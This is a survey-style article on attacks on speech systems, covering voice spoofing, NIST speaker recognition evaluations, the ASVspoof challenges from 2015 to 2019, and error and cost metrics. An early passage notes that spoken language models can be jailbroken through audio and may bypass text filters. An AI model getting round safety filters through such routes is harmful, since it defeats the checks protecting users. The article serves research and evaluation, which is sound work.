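# Adversarial robustness and safety in speech processing, from spoofing challenges to jailbreaks of spoken language models

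## Speech systems, the attacks on them and the communities that study them

Speech processing is the branch of engineering and computer science concerned with transcribing speech, recognising who is talking, and producing speech by machine. Banks use it to check callers' identities, and many people use it to dictate messages or talk to an assistant. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when somebody is trying to make it fail. For a speech system, the attacker might be a fraudster with a recording of a customer's voice, a researcher who adds a faint computed noise to a song, or a user who reads a forbidden request aloud to a chatbot.

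*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented attack on a voice authentication system to the 1990s, when researchers found that impostors could get past early products by playing back a recording.

### Four kinds of system

Speech recognition software turns speech into text for voice assistants, meeting transcription services and telephone surveillance, where it makes millions of hours of calls searchable. Someone attacking a voice assistant wants it to transcribe a command that people in the room do not notice, such as an order to unlock a door. A caller trying to evade surveillance only needs the transcript to be wrong. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in the security research overview *SoK*, call an attack "targeted" if it needs one particular output and "untargeted" if any error is enough.

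Speaker verification checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. A customer enrols by recording some speech, and the system stores a compact numerical summary of the voice to compare with later calls. The usual attack is spoofing, in which an attacker presents replayed, synthetic, converted or imitated speech to pass as another speaker. Researchers call genuine human speech bona fide. Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, argue that voice is more exposed than most biometrics because anyone can collect a sample in conversation or over the phone.

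Speech generation covers text-to-speech, which turns written text into speech, and voice conversion, which changes one speaker's voice into another's. Here the attacker is mostly a user of the system. Synthesisers in the 1970s followed hand-written acoustic rules, and those in the 1990s joined recorded fragments from large databases. Neither method made it easy to copy an arbitrary person's voice. Statistical models of the late 2000s could adapt to a new speaker from a fairly small amount of speech, and neural networks then brought the quality close to human recordings. By the early 2020s, according to Kamel and colleagues, an impersonator needed seconds of someone's speech rather than hours. They describe a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned a German chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000, and a 2024 video call with several faked executives that cost the engineering firm Arup $25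 million. They cite both as evidence that voice authentication is vulnerable, but in each case the fake fooled an employee, not a verification system.

Spoken language models take speech as input and often answer in speech. The older way to build a talking assistant is a cascade of speech recognition, a text model and text-to-speech. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* that a cascade keeps only the words, losing tone, emotion and the speaker's identity, and that it adds delay and compounds errors. A common alternative feeds the audio to the language model more directly. An encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors or discrete tokens, an adapter maps these into the space the language model uses for text, and the model generates its reply. This design may leave no transcript for a text filter to inspect. Attackers typically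 aim for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse.

### From the microphone to a decision

Suppose a customer phones her bank and speaks for three seconds. The telephone line delivers 8,000 samples of the sound wave per second. Software drops the silences and cuts the rest into short overlapping frames. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a typical verifier, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built as a baseline for the evaluation. In this verifier, each frame lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so three seconds of speech give about 300 frames. The features recorded for each frame are the energies in 64 frequency bands, spaced roughly as in human hearing.

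A neural network that NIST trained to tell nearly 14,000 speakers apart condenses all the frames into one list of 512 numbers, called the embedding. Another component compares this with the embedding from enrolment and produces a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank accepts the caller.

Speech recognition follows most of these steps but differs at the end. The model gives a probability for every character in every frame, and a decoder then turns a raw string like "llo-ockk" into "lock".

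Sahidullah and colleagues, following an international standard, mark nine points where an attacker could intervene: the microphone, the transmission line, the feature extractor, the features, the classifier, the speaker database, the stored voice reference, the score and the final decision. Attacking most of these requires breaking into the bank's computers, which is a problem for ordinary computer security. Speech researchers concentrate on the microphone and the transmission line, where the attacker needs only to supply audio. They call it physical access when the attacker plays sound to the microphone, and logical access when the attacker inserts a signal after it.

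A loudspeaker, a room and a second microphone all distort a signal, and telephone networks compress it and lose pieces of it. Kamel and colleagues conclude that finely computed perturbations work well for an attacker with full access to the model but often fail when played over the air, whereas cloned speech succeeds without any access to the model. An attacker who can slip doctored recordings into the training data can also corrupt the model itself before any call takes place. Kamel and colleagues consider this attack, known as data poisoning, underexplored in audio.

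### Two kinds of error, and why rarity matters

A verifier can fail by accepting an impostor (a false acceptance) or by rejecting the claimed speaker (a false rejection). Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The table shows the decisions at three thresholds for ten invented trials, five by the claimed speaker and five by impostors.

| Score | Who was speaking | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 |
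|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | claimed speaker | accept | accept | accept |
| 7.8 | claimed speaker | accept | accept | accept |
| 6.4 | claimed speaker | accept | accept | reject (error) |
| 6.1 | impostor | accept (error) | accept (error) | reject |
| 5.9 | claimed speaker | accept | accept | reject (error) |
| 4.0 | impostor | accept (error) | reject | reject |
| 3.2 | claimed speaker | accept | reject (error) | reject (error) |
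| 2.7 | impostor | reject | reject | reject |
| 1.5 | impostor | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.8 | impostor | reject | reject | reject |
| | **False acceptances** | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| | **False rejections** | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

At a threshold of 5 the two error rates are the same, so this system's equal error rate is 20%. A lower rate is better. *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (Gonzalez-Rodriguez, 2014) explains that the equal error rate summarises how far apart the two groups of scores lie, but that systems with quite different error curves can have the same rate.

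The equal error rate also doesn't account for how common attacks are. Many banks would want a separate spoofing detector alongside the verifier to score each call as bona fide or spoofed. Suppose the detector has an equal error rate of 1% and the bank takes 100,000 calls a day, 100 of which are attacks. The detector catches 99 attacks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine calls, so only 9% of its 1,098 alarms are real. With 10 attacks a day and the same equal error rate, about 1% of the alarms are real.

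NIST therefore scores verifiers with a detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates:

cost = C_miss × P_target × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × P_fa

P_miss is the false rejection rate and P_fa is the false acceptance rate. NIST calls a false acceptance a "false alarm" because its task is to find a target speaker. For a spoofing detector, a false alarm instead means flagging a genuine caller as fake. The C terms are the assumed costs of each error, and P_target is the assumed share of trials in which the right person is speaking. In the evaluation plan for its 2024 round, NIST (2024) set both costs to 1 and averaged the results for P_target values of 0.01 and 0.005. It also divided the cost by the cost of rejecting everybody. When P_target is 0.01, the result is P_miss + 99 × P_fa.

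A verifier at its 1% equal error point would then get 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.00. A program that rejected every trial without processing any audio would get the same score. The verifier could do much better at a stricter threshold, and this metric rewards systems that perform well there. Przybocki, Martin and Le (2006), in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, called equal error rate "very intuitive" but said NIST preferred operating points where false acceptances are much rarer than misses. With the costs they used, the weight on false acceptances was 9.9. NIST has since moved further in that direction, starting with the metric announced in *The NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010), which penalised false acceptances more heavily.

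Equal error rate is still widely used, presumably because it doesn't require agreement on how to weigh false acceptances against false rejections. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) makes it the main measure for a speaker verification challenge aligned with the Interspeech 2026 conference.

### The NIST evaluations

Much of the speech field's approach to testing comes from NIST, which began its speaker recognition evaluations in 1996 with 10 systems and 4,000 trials. Greenberg (2024) counts about 20 rounds since then in *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, with recent rounds typically involving hundreds of systems and millions of trials. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that the 2024 round drew 11 teams from 26 sites.

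The procedure has changed little. NIST publishes a plan that sets out the task, the metric and the rules. In the compulsory part of the 2024 round, every team had to train on the same speech data, so that better results would reflect better methods rather than more recordings. NIST then sent out test audio without the answers, and the teams ran their systems on their own machines and returned only scores. They had to judge each trial separately and were not allowed to listen to the test recordings. Afterwards, each team had to send someone to a workshop to explain its system.

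Participants may publish their own results, but may not advertise a rank or compare themselves with a named rival without that rival's consent. Przybocki and colleagues explain that this rule is meant to let sites try high-risk techniques without fear of public embarrassment. They also report that the best equal error rate halved between 2004 and 2005. To check whether the 2005 data were easier, a couple of sites ran their "mothballed" 2004 systems on them. The new data did seem slightly easier, but this explained only a small part of the gain.

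The arrangement relies on trust, since the test audio sits on the participants' computers. In early 2024 NIST announced a pilot of a stricter format, the *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation*, in which teams submit their software and never receive the test data. The *Challenge Description* for the TidyVoice Challenge credits the NIST series with advancing the technology, but criticises its data for being proprietary and covering few languages.

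For security, the bigger limitation is that the impostors were not trying to impersonate anyone. The 2021 audio test had 132,038 trials with the right speaker and 5,899,731 with the wrong one. The wrong speakers were volunteers who had phoned friends and family or filmed themselves, and each of these trials paired one volunteer's voice with another's enrolment. ASVspoof, the series of spoofing challenges that began in 2015, kept the practice of using shared data and common metrics but replaced these impostors with attacks.

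### Noise is not an adversary

Speech researchers worked on robustness to bad conditions long before they worried about attackers. Gonzalez-Rodriguez reports that systems trained on telephone speech had an equal error rate of 2% on telephone test recordings and between 4% and 8% on recordings from other microphones. Switching language between enrolment and test raised the rate from 3% to 8%. One standard remedy is to train on degraded speech. The 2021 NIST baseline, for example, used copies of its training recordings with added babble, general noise and music.

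Sahidullah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded target speakers from a distance and replayed the recordings through telephone channels. The attack raised the equal error rate from 1% to almost 70%.

A speech system's average performance under typical conditions is a fair guide to how it will handle background noise in use, because the noise isn't chosen to make the system fail. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures and can reuse any that work. A system that handles every noise condition in its test set may therefore still fail on an input designed to break it.

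Making a speaker verifier robust to different channels can conflict with protecting it from replay attacks. One way to detect a replayed recording is to look for traces of the extra microphone and loudspeaker, but engineers have spent decades designing verifiers to ignore such channel differences so that customers can call from any phone. Sahidullah and colleagues suspect that modern channel compensation could therefore leave some verifiers open to replay. The call for papers of Odyssey 2026, *The Speaker and Language Recognition Workshop*, lists adversarial attacks with spoofing and voice biometrics security, but puts new channels and acoustic environments under "Robustness and Generalization".

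### What the attacker knows

An attack result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Papers most often specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which small change to the audio will change the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

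Few criminals have white-box access to a bank's verifier. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, justifies assuming such access as a test against the worst case. How far the results apply to a closed commercial product depends on whether an attack computed on one model also works on another. Attacks on image models often transfer in this way, but Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks on speech recognition made with the optimisation methods of 2020 almost never did, even between two copies of a model trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed.

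Authors define these labels differently. An attacker who receives confidence scores from an online service is a black-box attacker in NIST's taxonomy but a "grey-box" one for Kamel and colleagues, who reserve "black-box" for attackers who learn only whether the system accepted or rejected them. Two papers can therefore report black-box success rates for attackers with quite different powers.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. An evaluation without adaptive attacks measures how well the defence stops attackers who do not know it exists. A detector might catch nearly every attack in a public dataset but miss most attacks by someone who has studied the detector. Usage of this term varies too. Kamel and colleagues call an attack adaptive when it adjusts to feedback from the target over repeated attempts, which an attacker can do without knowing anything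 about the defence.

### Three research communities

Three groups of researchers work on these problems and publish at different venues. Speech researchers meet at Interspeech, at ICASSP (a large signal processing conference) and at Odyssey, a smaller workshop on speaker and language recognition. They usually compare systems through shared challenges in the NIST style, using an error rate averaged over a fixed set of recordings. Computer security researchers publish at USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and CCS. They tend to start from an attacker and ask whether an attack works on a real product and what resources it requires. Machine learning researchers, who publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly treat audio as one kind of input among several. Much of the work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by optimisation so that a model errs while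 a person notices little or nothing, began with images.

These are tendencies, and many people publish in more than one of these communities. But the groups developed separate vocabularies, and the abbreviation ASR causes confusion. Speech researchers use it for automatic speech recognition, while many people who study attacks use it for attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's result. Kamel and colleagues use it both ways in a single sentence about which papers they left out.

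## The 2013 Interspeech session and the first spoofing challenge

Speaker verification researchers had known since the 1990s that replayed and synthetic speech could get past their systems, but they had studied the problem in small, separate projects. In August 2013, Nicholas Evans, Tomi Kinnunen, Junichi Yamagishi and Sébastien Marcel organised a special session on spoofing at the Interspeech conference in Lyon. The call for papers covered defences, new vulnerabilities, databases, test protocols and metrics. The session led to the first ASVspoof challenge in 2015.

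### Results before 2013

As an overview for the session, Evans, Kinnunen and Yamagishi, in *Spoofing and countermeasures for automatic speaker verification*, collected the results of earlier attacks.

| Attack | Measure | Ordinary impostors | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human impersonation | false acceptance | close to 0% | 10% to 60% |
| Synthetic speech, 20 speakers | false acceptance | 0% | over 70% |
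| Synthetic speech, about 300 speakers | false acceptance | under 1% | 91% |
| Voice conversion, most robust of five verifiers | false acceptance | 3% | over 17% |
| Replay of distant recordings | equal error rate | 1% | almost 70% |
| Optimised "artificial signals" | equal error rate | 10% | almost 80% |

An equal error rate above 50% means that the verifier tended to give the fakes higher scores than the real customers.

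The studies used different datasets and verifiers, and some were small. The 91% is also in some doubt, because Wu, De Leon and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-Spoofing for Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, give 86% and 81% for the two verifiers in what appears to be the same work. By any of these figures, the verifiers accepted most of the synthetic speech, although they almost never accepted an ordinary impostor.

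The organisers were less worried about human mimics. In one study, amateurs succeeded only if their natural voice already resembled the target's, and in another, professionals did no better than amateurs. Impersonators mostly copy a person's rhythm and style, which listeners notice but verifiers of the time made little use of. Listeners could usually tell that something was wrong with speech produced by voice conversion, but all five verifiers tested were susceptible to it.

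The artificial signals came from a 2012 experiment by Alegre, Vipperla and colleagues, in *On the vulnerability of automatic speaker recognition to spoofing attacks*. They sound like tones and contain no intelligible speech. The researchers assumed an attacker with their own verifier and recordings of the target, and used an optimisation program to find sounds that maximised this verifier's score. They then tested the sounds on two other verifiers. The equal error rate rose from 8.5% to 77.3% on one and from 4.8% to 64.3% on the other, which had extra protection against channel differences. Ordinary voice conversion in the same set-up raised the rates to only 32.6% and 24.8%.

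So at least one group was already optimising its attack against a model's score, which is the basic idea of an adversarial example, although any listener would have noticed this attack. The stand-in and both targets came from the same software toolkit and used the same acoustic features, so the experiment is weak evidence about attacks on an unfamiliar commercial product. The attack was also not designed to evade a spoofing detector, and Alegre and colleagues thought that some defences would be trivial, such as checking whether the audio resembles speech.

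Evans and colleagues also avoided overstating the danger. Most of the attacks they reviewed needed expensive technology, and fairly simple detectors could catch some of them. They wanted a proper risk assessment as well as better defences.

### Detectors that knew what to look for

Most early detectors looked for a flaw in one particular generator. Evans, Yamagishi and Kinnunen gave examples of this approach's limits in a 2013 article for IEEE SLTC's *Speech and Language Processing Technical Committee Newsletter*. One detector relied on a common conversion method's failure to reproduce natural phase, the relative timing of the components of a sound wave. It would probably miss speech from another conversion method, which keeps the phase of the impostor's real speech. Speech from that second method varies too little from moment to moment, and a detector built to find this flaw had an equal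 error rate below 3%, but there was no reason to expect it to work on other generators.

Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) explain in *ASVspoof*, their journal article on the challenge, that the same researchers typically generated the spoofed speech and built the detector. Studies also used different data. Those on synthesis tended to use clean studio recordings, while those on voice conversion used telephone calls with channel noise from the NIST evaluations. Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2015) point out in *SAS* that this made it hard to tell whether conversion or synthesis was the more effective attack.

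In *ASVspoof 2015*, the evaluation plan for the 2015 challenge, organisers Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2014) also note that researchers had generally developed attacks with full knowledge of the verifier, and detectors with full knowledge of the attack. They concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated both the threat and the quality of the defences.

Some evidence suggested that a broader defence was possible. At the conference, Alegre, Vipperla and colleagues (2013) presented a detector optimised for voice conversion that also gave robust protection against synthetic speech and artificial signals (*A new speaker verification spoofing countermeasure based on local binary patterns*).

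### What the organisers borrowed

One model for the spoofing challenge came from within speech research. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues, 2021), written by the organisers of ASVspoof and a related privacy challenge, credits NIST with pioneering shared, independently scored evaluations. However, NIST had no collection of spoofed speech.

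Researchers in other branches of biometrics did have such collections. They had held competitions in detecting fake fingerprints since 2009, and others for faces and irises followed. The European Union was funding TABULA RASA, a project on spoofing across many kinds of biometrics, which started in December 2010. Its aims included draft standards for testing spoofing attacks, systems that combine several biometrics, and less familiar biometrics such as gait, veins and heartbeat. The project part-funded the artificial signals experiment and the 2013 overview.

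Evans and colleagues describe the evaluation scheme that TABULA RASA was drafting. A spoofing detector sits in front of the verifier, and testers set it to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of genuine attempts. They plot four error curves: ordinary impostors with the detector off and on, and spoofing attacks with the detector off and on. The two curves for ordinary impostors show how many more genuine customers the combined system turns away, and the two for attacks show how much protection the detector adds. These effects would matter to a bank, but the scheme needs a new set of curves for every detector setting. Evans and colleagues wanted a simpler metric that still covered the whole system.

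### The SAS corpus

Before holding a competition, the organisers needed a large and varied collection of spoofed speech. This collection was called the Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing (SAS) corpus. Zhizheng Wu, then at the University of Edinburgh, is listed first on the main publications about both the corpus and the challenge.

The corpus starts from clean recordings of 106 speakers of British English. Wu and colleagues built the first version with two text-to-speech systems and seven voice conversion systems. They wrote separate instructions for producing attacks so specialists in speech synthesis could contribute without knowing anything about speaker verification. Each spoofed recording has the same words as a recording by an ordinary impostor, so the two can be compared directly.

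One of the most effective attacks used Festvox, a free voice conversion toolkit. For male voices and one of the verifiers, it raised the false acceptance rate from 0.66% to 99.2%. The equal error rate in the same test was only 28%, because it is calculated at a threshold chosen after the attack to balance false acceptances and false rejections. The 99.2% was measured at a threshold set beforehand using ordinary impostors, as a bank would set it. Giving the verifier ten times as much enrolment speech made it better at rejecting ordinary impostors but didn't help against this attack.

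### How ASVspoof 2015 worked

The challenge used ten attacks, labelled S1 to S10, from an enlarged version of the corpus. Seven used voice conversion and three used text-to-speech. The organisers gave participants examples of S1 to S5, which they called "known" attacks, and kept S6 to S10 for the final test as "unknown" attacks. They chose the known attacks because they were simple or relied on free software, so even a non-expert could have used them. The unknown attacks were generally more sophisticated.

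The organisers split the 106 speakers into three groups with no overlap: 25 for training, 35 for tuning and 46 for the test. The test contained 9,404 genuine recordings and 184,000 spoofed ones, each one or two seconds long. Teams received the test audio on 6 February 2015 and had two weeks to return a score for every recording. The rules followed NIST's, and the main entry could use only the training data provided. The organisers calculated an equal error rate for each of the ten attacks and ranked the teams by the average.

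Twenty-eight teams from 16 countries asked for the data and 16 submitted results. The organisers published the ranking under letters instead of names. The table gives equal error rates, in per cent, for four of the top nine systems and the last-placed system.

| System | Known attacks (S1–S5) | Unknown attacks S6–S9 | Unknown attack S10 | All unknown attacks | All ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
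| A (1st) | 0.408 | 0.394 | 8.490 | 2.013 | 1.211 |
| B (2nd) | 0.008 | 0.009 | 19.571 | 3.922 | 1.965 |
| D (4th) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 26.142 | 5.231 | 2.617 |
| I (9th) | 0.005 | 0.839 | 32.651 | 7.447 | 3.726 |
| P (16th) | 21.206 | 15.763 | 46.102 | 21.831 | 21.518 |

### One attack made most of the difference

In a newsletter article after the event, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) reported that the best system had an error rate of about 0.5% on known attacks and 2% on unknown ones. They concluded that spoofing detection was far from solved. *ASVspoof 2015*, the official challenge paper (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015), gives the lowest error on unknown attacks as 671 times the lowest on known attacks. But this compares System A's error on unknown attacks with System D's on known attacks. For System A alone, the ratio is about five.

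Even that ratio is mostly due to S10. System A did as well on S6 to S9 as on the attacks it had trained on, and the top eleven systems all had error rates below 1% on those four attacks. On S10, their error rates ranged from 8.5% to 43.6%.

S6 to S9 had a lot in common with the training examples. Eight of the ten attacks, including all four of these, used the same vocoder, a program that builds a sound wave from a description of its acoustic properties. S10 used no vocoder and instead joined recorded fragments of the target's speech, much as synthesisers did in the 1990s. Many of the detectors had presumably learned to recognise traces of a vocoder, which would explain why they coped with new conversion methods but not with an old form of synthesis. An ordinary fraudster could also have made S10, since the organisers used a free toolkit called MaryTTS.

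Wu and colleagues report in their journal article that a later system cut the error on S10 to about 1% and the average error to 0.255%, using a frequency analysis with finer detail at low pitches. By then, though, researchers knew that S10 had caused the trouble, so it was effectively no longer an unknown attack. Detectors did much worse when they were trained on the ASVspoof data and tested on a different spoofing database, or the reverse. Background noise also degraded their performance badly. In a listening experiment with 100 native English speakers on a subset of the data, automatic detectors outperformed the listeners on every attack except S10.

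Averaging also made the systems look more accurate than they would be in use, because the equal error rate for each attack was calculated with a different threshold. A bank has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack is coming. When the organisers pooled the scores for all ten attacks and used a single threshold, the error rates were on average 65% higher than the official figures.

### Testing detectors without a verifier

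The organisers said they cared most about how spoofing and detectors affect speaker verification, but they left the verifier out of the challenge, partly so that teams without expertise in speaker verification could enter. A combined score would also have made detectors hard to compare, because if two teams used different verifiers, a better result could have come from either the detector or the verifier.

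Wu and colleagues checked beforehand that the attacks worked against a speaker verifier. S10, the hardest attack for most detectors to catch, was also the most effective against the verifier, raising its equal error rate from 0.42% on ordinary impostors to 45.79%. S2, which only adjusts the overall balance between low and high frequencies, raised it to just 0.87%. The ranking nevertheless gave S2 and S10 equal weight, so a team lost as much for missing fakes that a verifier would have rejected anyway as for missing fakes that it would have accepted.

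Bonastre and colleagues later argued that detectors should be assessed in tandem with speaker verification, because a detector can also reject genuine users. Later editions of ASVspoof adopted a metric for this joint assessment.

### What participants wanted changed

At the 2015 special session in Dresden, the organisers held an open feedback discussion. According to their newsletter article, participants asked for replay and impersonation attacks, noise and channel effects, better metrics, and tests of text-dependent verification, in which the user speaks a set phrase. Some proposed comparing detectors with human listeners, or studying how much of a target's speech an attacker needs. Participants also raised the broader criticism that spoofing is only one way to compromise a speaker verification system, and said the organisers should work more with forensic specialists and speech synthesis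 developers.

The organisers agreed with much of this. They thought replay might well be the most common attack in practice, because it needs no expertise and only everyday equipment. They acknowledged that the clean recordings were a limitation. The codecs that compress telephone speech work similarly to some speech generators, so a detector trained on studio audio might label a genuine phone call as fake. They also warned against using the results to rank the attacks by severity, because the people who made the attacks had put in varying amounts of effort and training speech.

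### What "unknown attack" meant

In the extended paper on the SAS corpus, Wu and colleagues define an "unknown attacker" as a spoofing system whose output was not available when the detector was trained. Speech synthesis researchers made S6 to S10 using existing methods and finished the audio before the teams had built their entries. Nobody tried to make S10 difficult to detect or altered an attack after seeing which ones the detectors caught.

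Testing detectors on attacks withheld from training is still useful because new speech generators appear all the time, and a detector that works only on the ones in its training data will soon be obsolete. Withholding half the attacks exposed a weakness that the older studies would have missed, since System D looked almost perfect on everything except S10.

The first spoofing challenge did not test systems against attackers who adapt to the defence. The organisers had reason to avoid such tests, because they regarded an attacker's full knowledge of the verifier as a flaw in earlier experiments rather than a useful worst case.

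A fraudster who simply tried all ten generators and kept the most successful would raise System A's equal error rate from an average of 1.2% to 8.5%, and System D's to 26%. Wu and colleagues accept in the challenge paper that fraudsters will probably concentrate on whatever works best, so the error rates for the most effective attacks may be more representative than the average. But even those rates come from generators that nobody had adjusted to get past a particular detector.

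## The spoofing challenges of 2017 to 2022

The organisers of ASVspoof 2015 ran further challenges in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The number of teams rose from 16 in 2015 to 49 in 2017 and 62 in 2019, then fell to 54 in 2021. Researchers mostly reported progress in spoofing detection as lower error rates on the challenge data, so the organisers' choice of attacks, recordings and metric strongly influenced what detectors became good at.

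### Replay in 2017

The 2017 challenge contained only replay attacks, which participants in 2015 had asked for. The organisers re-recorded set phrases from RedDots, an existing speech collection, through about 60 combinations of room, loudspeaker and microphone. Sahidullah and colleagues describe the aim as testing detectors "out in the wild" instead of on clean studio audio. The scoring also switched from a separate threshold for each attack to a single threshold for all of them.

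Of the 113 teams that requested the data, 49 submitted results, and the best had an equal error rate of about 6.7%. According to *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (2018), one combination of room, loudspeaker and recorder appeared in both the training set and the tuning set. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) mentions other inconsistencies, which the organisers corrected in a second version of the data.

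Researchers still use this dataset. *Robust Spoofed Speech Detection via Temporal Pyramid Modeling* (2026) uses it as the main benchmark and reports a test set of 1,298 genuine and 12,008 replayed recordings. It describes this imbalance as reflecting real-world conditions, although most banks would receive far more genuine calls than attacks. The equal error rate does not account for the proportion of attacks, which was one reason to replace that metric.

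### A cost for the detector and the verifier together

Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the tandem detection cost function in *t-DCF*. It extends NIST's detection cost to cover a spoofing detector and a speaker verifier working together. The version below is the simpler one from *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020), with the symbols renamed.

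The detector handles each call first and passes on whatever it considers genuine, and the verifier then decides whether the voice is the customer's. Five error rates describe the pair:

- D_rej is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects.
- D_acc is the share of spoofed speech that the detector lets through.
- V_rej is the share of customers that the verifier rejects.
- V_imp is the share of ordinary impostors that the verifier accepts.
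- V_spoof is the share of spoofed recordings that the verifier accepts.

The pair can go wrong in four ways.

| Caller | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | the detector rejects the call | D_rej |
| Customer | the detector passes the call, but the verifier rejects it | (1 − D_rej) × V_rej |
| Ordinary impostor | both systems accept the call | (1 − D_rej) × V_imp |
| Spoofing attacker | both systems accept the call | D_acc × V_spoof |

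Multiplying the rates assumes that the two systems make errors independently. Kinnunen and colleagues concede that this assumption may not hold when both systems process the same recording, but making it lets different teams measure the two systems separately.

The next step is to multiply each rate by the cost of the error and by the assumed share of such callers, and add up the results:

cost = C_miss × P_target × [D_rej + (1 − D_rej) × V_rej] + C_fa × P_imp × (1 − D_rej) × V_imp + C_spoof × P_spoof × D_acc × V_spoof

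In the challenge the organisers supplied the verifier and fixed its threshold, so only D_rej and D_acc could vary. Collecting the terms gives

cost = C0 + C1 × D_rej + C2 × D_acc

where

- C0 = C_miss × P_target × V_rej + C_fa × P_imp × V_imp
- C1 = C_miss × P_target − C0
- C2 = C_spoof × P_spoof × V_spoof

C0 is the cost of the verifier's errors, which remains even if the detector is perfect. C2 grows with V_spoof, so the penalty for missing an attack is proportional to how often the verifier accepts that attack.

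Kinnunen and colleagues imagine a bank that assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a customer and 10 to accepting either kind of impostor. In one of their settings, 5% of calls are spoofing attacks, and 99% of the rest come from the right customer. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of customers, accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and accepts 60% of spoofed recordings. The cost is about 0.021 + 0.92 × D_rej + 0.30 × D_acc, where D_rej is the share of genuine speech the detector rejects and D_acc is the share of fakes it accepts. A detector with both error rates at 1% gives a cost of 0.033. One that rejects only 0.1% of genuine speech but misses 3% of the fakes gives a cost of 0.031, so it is the better choice for this bank.

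If the same verifier accepts only 2% of the spoofed recordings, C2 falls from 0.30 to 0.01. A detector that catches every fake but rejects 1% of genuine callers then has almost no net benefit. Catching these weak attacks would count as much as catching strong ones if detectors were judged by equal error rate alone.

The organisers divide the cost by that of a detector that accepts everything or rejects everything, whichever has the lower cost, so a score of 1 means the detector is useless. They also report the lowest cost over all possible thresholds, which makes detectors look better than they would in use, because finding the best threshold requires knowing the correct labels. When Kinnunen and colleagues instead chose the threshold on the development data, as a user would have to, the cost of the best 2019 system for detecting synthetic and converted speech rose from 0.037 to 0.326.

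### Neural speech and simulated rooms in 2019

ASVspoof 2019 was the first edition to rank entries by the tandem cost. It had separate tasks for logical access, with synthetic and converted speech, and physical access, with replayed recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses the best entries from the 62 teams that took part.

For logical access, the organisers and 19 outside contributors used 17 speech generators, including neural networks such as WaveNet whose output listeners could mistake for human speech. Six supplied the training data, and the other 11 appeared only in the test. The source recordings came from VCTK, a collection of English sentences read aloud in a room with almost no echo.

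The best entry combined seven neural networks and had an equal error rate of 0.22%, compared with 1.86% for the runner-up. Its tandem cost was 0.069, compared with 0.063 for a perfect detector. The organisers concluded that detection had kept pace with speech synthesis.

They also looked for each system's worst attack, which in every case was a voice conversion method labelled A17. The winner's cost on this attack was 0.44, over six times its overall figure, but even a perfect detector's cost would have been 0.42. This is because the cost is measured as a share of the harm done without a detector, and A17 did little harm. The published figures imply that the verifier accepted A17 less than a tenth as often as the average attack. A17 was still very hard to detect, and some of the leading single-model entries did no better against it than no detector at all.

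For physical access, the organisers simulated the rooms, microphones and loudspeakers in software, which gave them plenty of data under controlled conditions. The winning system had an equal error rate of 0.39%. But the organisers had also hidden 2,700 real recordings from three offices and meeting rooms among the test files, without counting them in the ranking. The winning system's rate on these was 30.7%. One of the organisers' own baselines, a much simpler model that had done far worse than the top teams on simulated data, had a rate of 12.7%.

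Nautsch and colleagues call the gap a cause for concern and think background noise is the likely reason, because the simulated rooms had none. They also advise against reading the drop in replay error rates since 2017 as progress, because the 2017 recordings were noisy. Some of that noise came from the original speech collection rather than from replay.

### The length of a silence

A detector is supposed to find traces that a speech generator leaves in the sound. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that genuine recordings in the 2019 logical access data tended to have longer silences at the start and end than the fakes, which gave detectors an easier cue. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the systems produce little of it.

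To measure how much this cue revealed, the researchers trained a small neural network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. The network's equal error rate on the test set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained four full detectors with and without the silences.

| Detector | Equal error rate with silences | Equal error rate with silences trimmed |
|---|---|---|
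| RawNet2 (an official 2021 baseline) | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| Residual network | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 8.3% | 27.3% |

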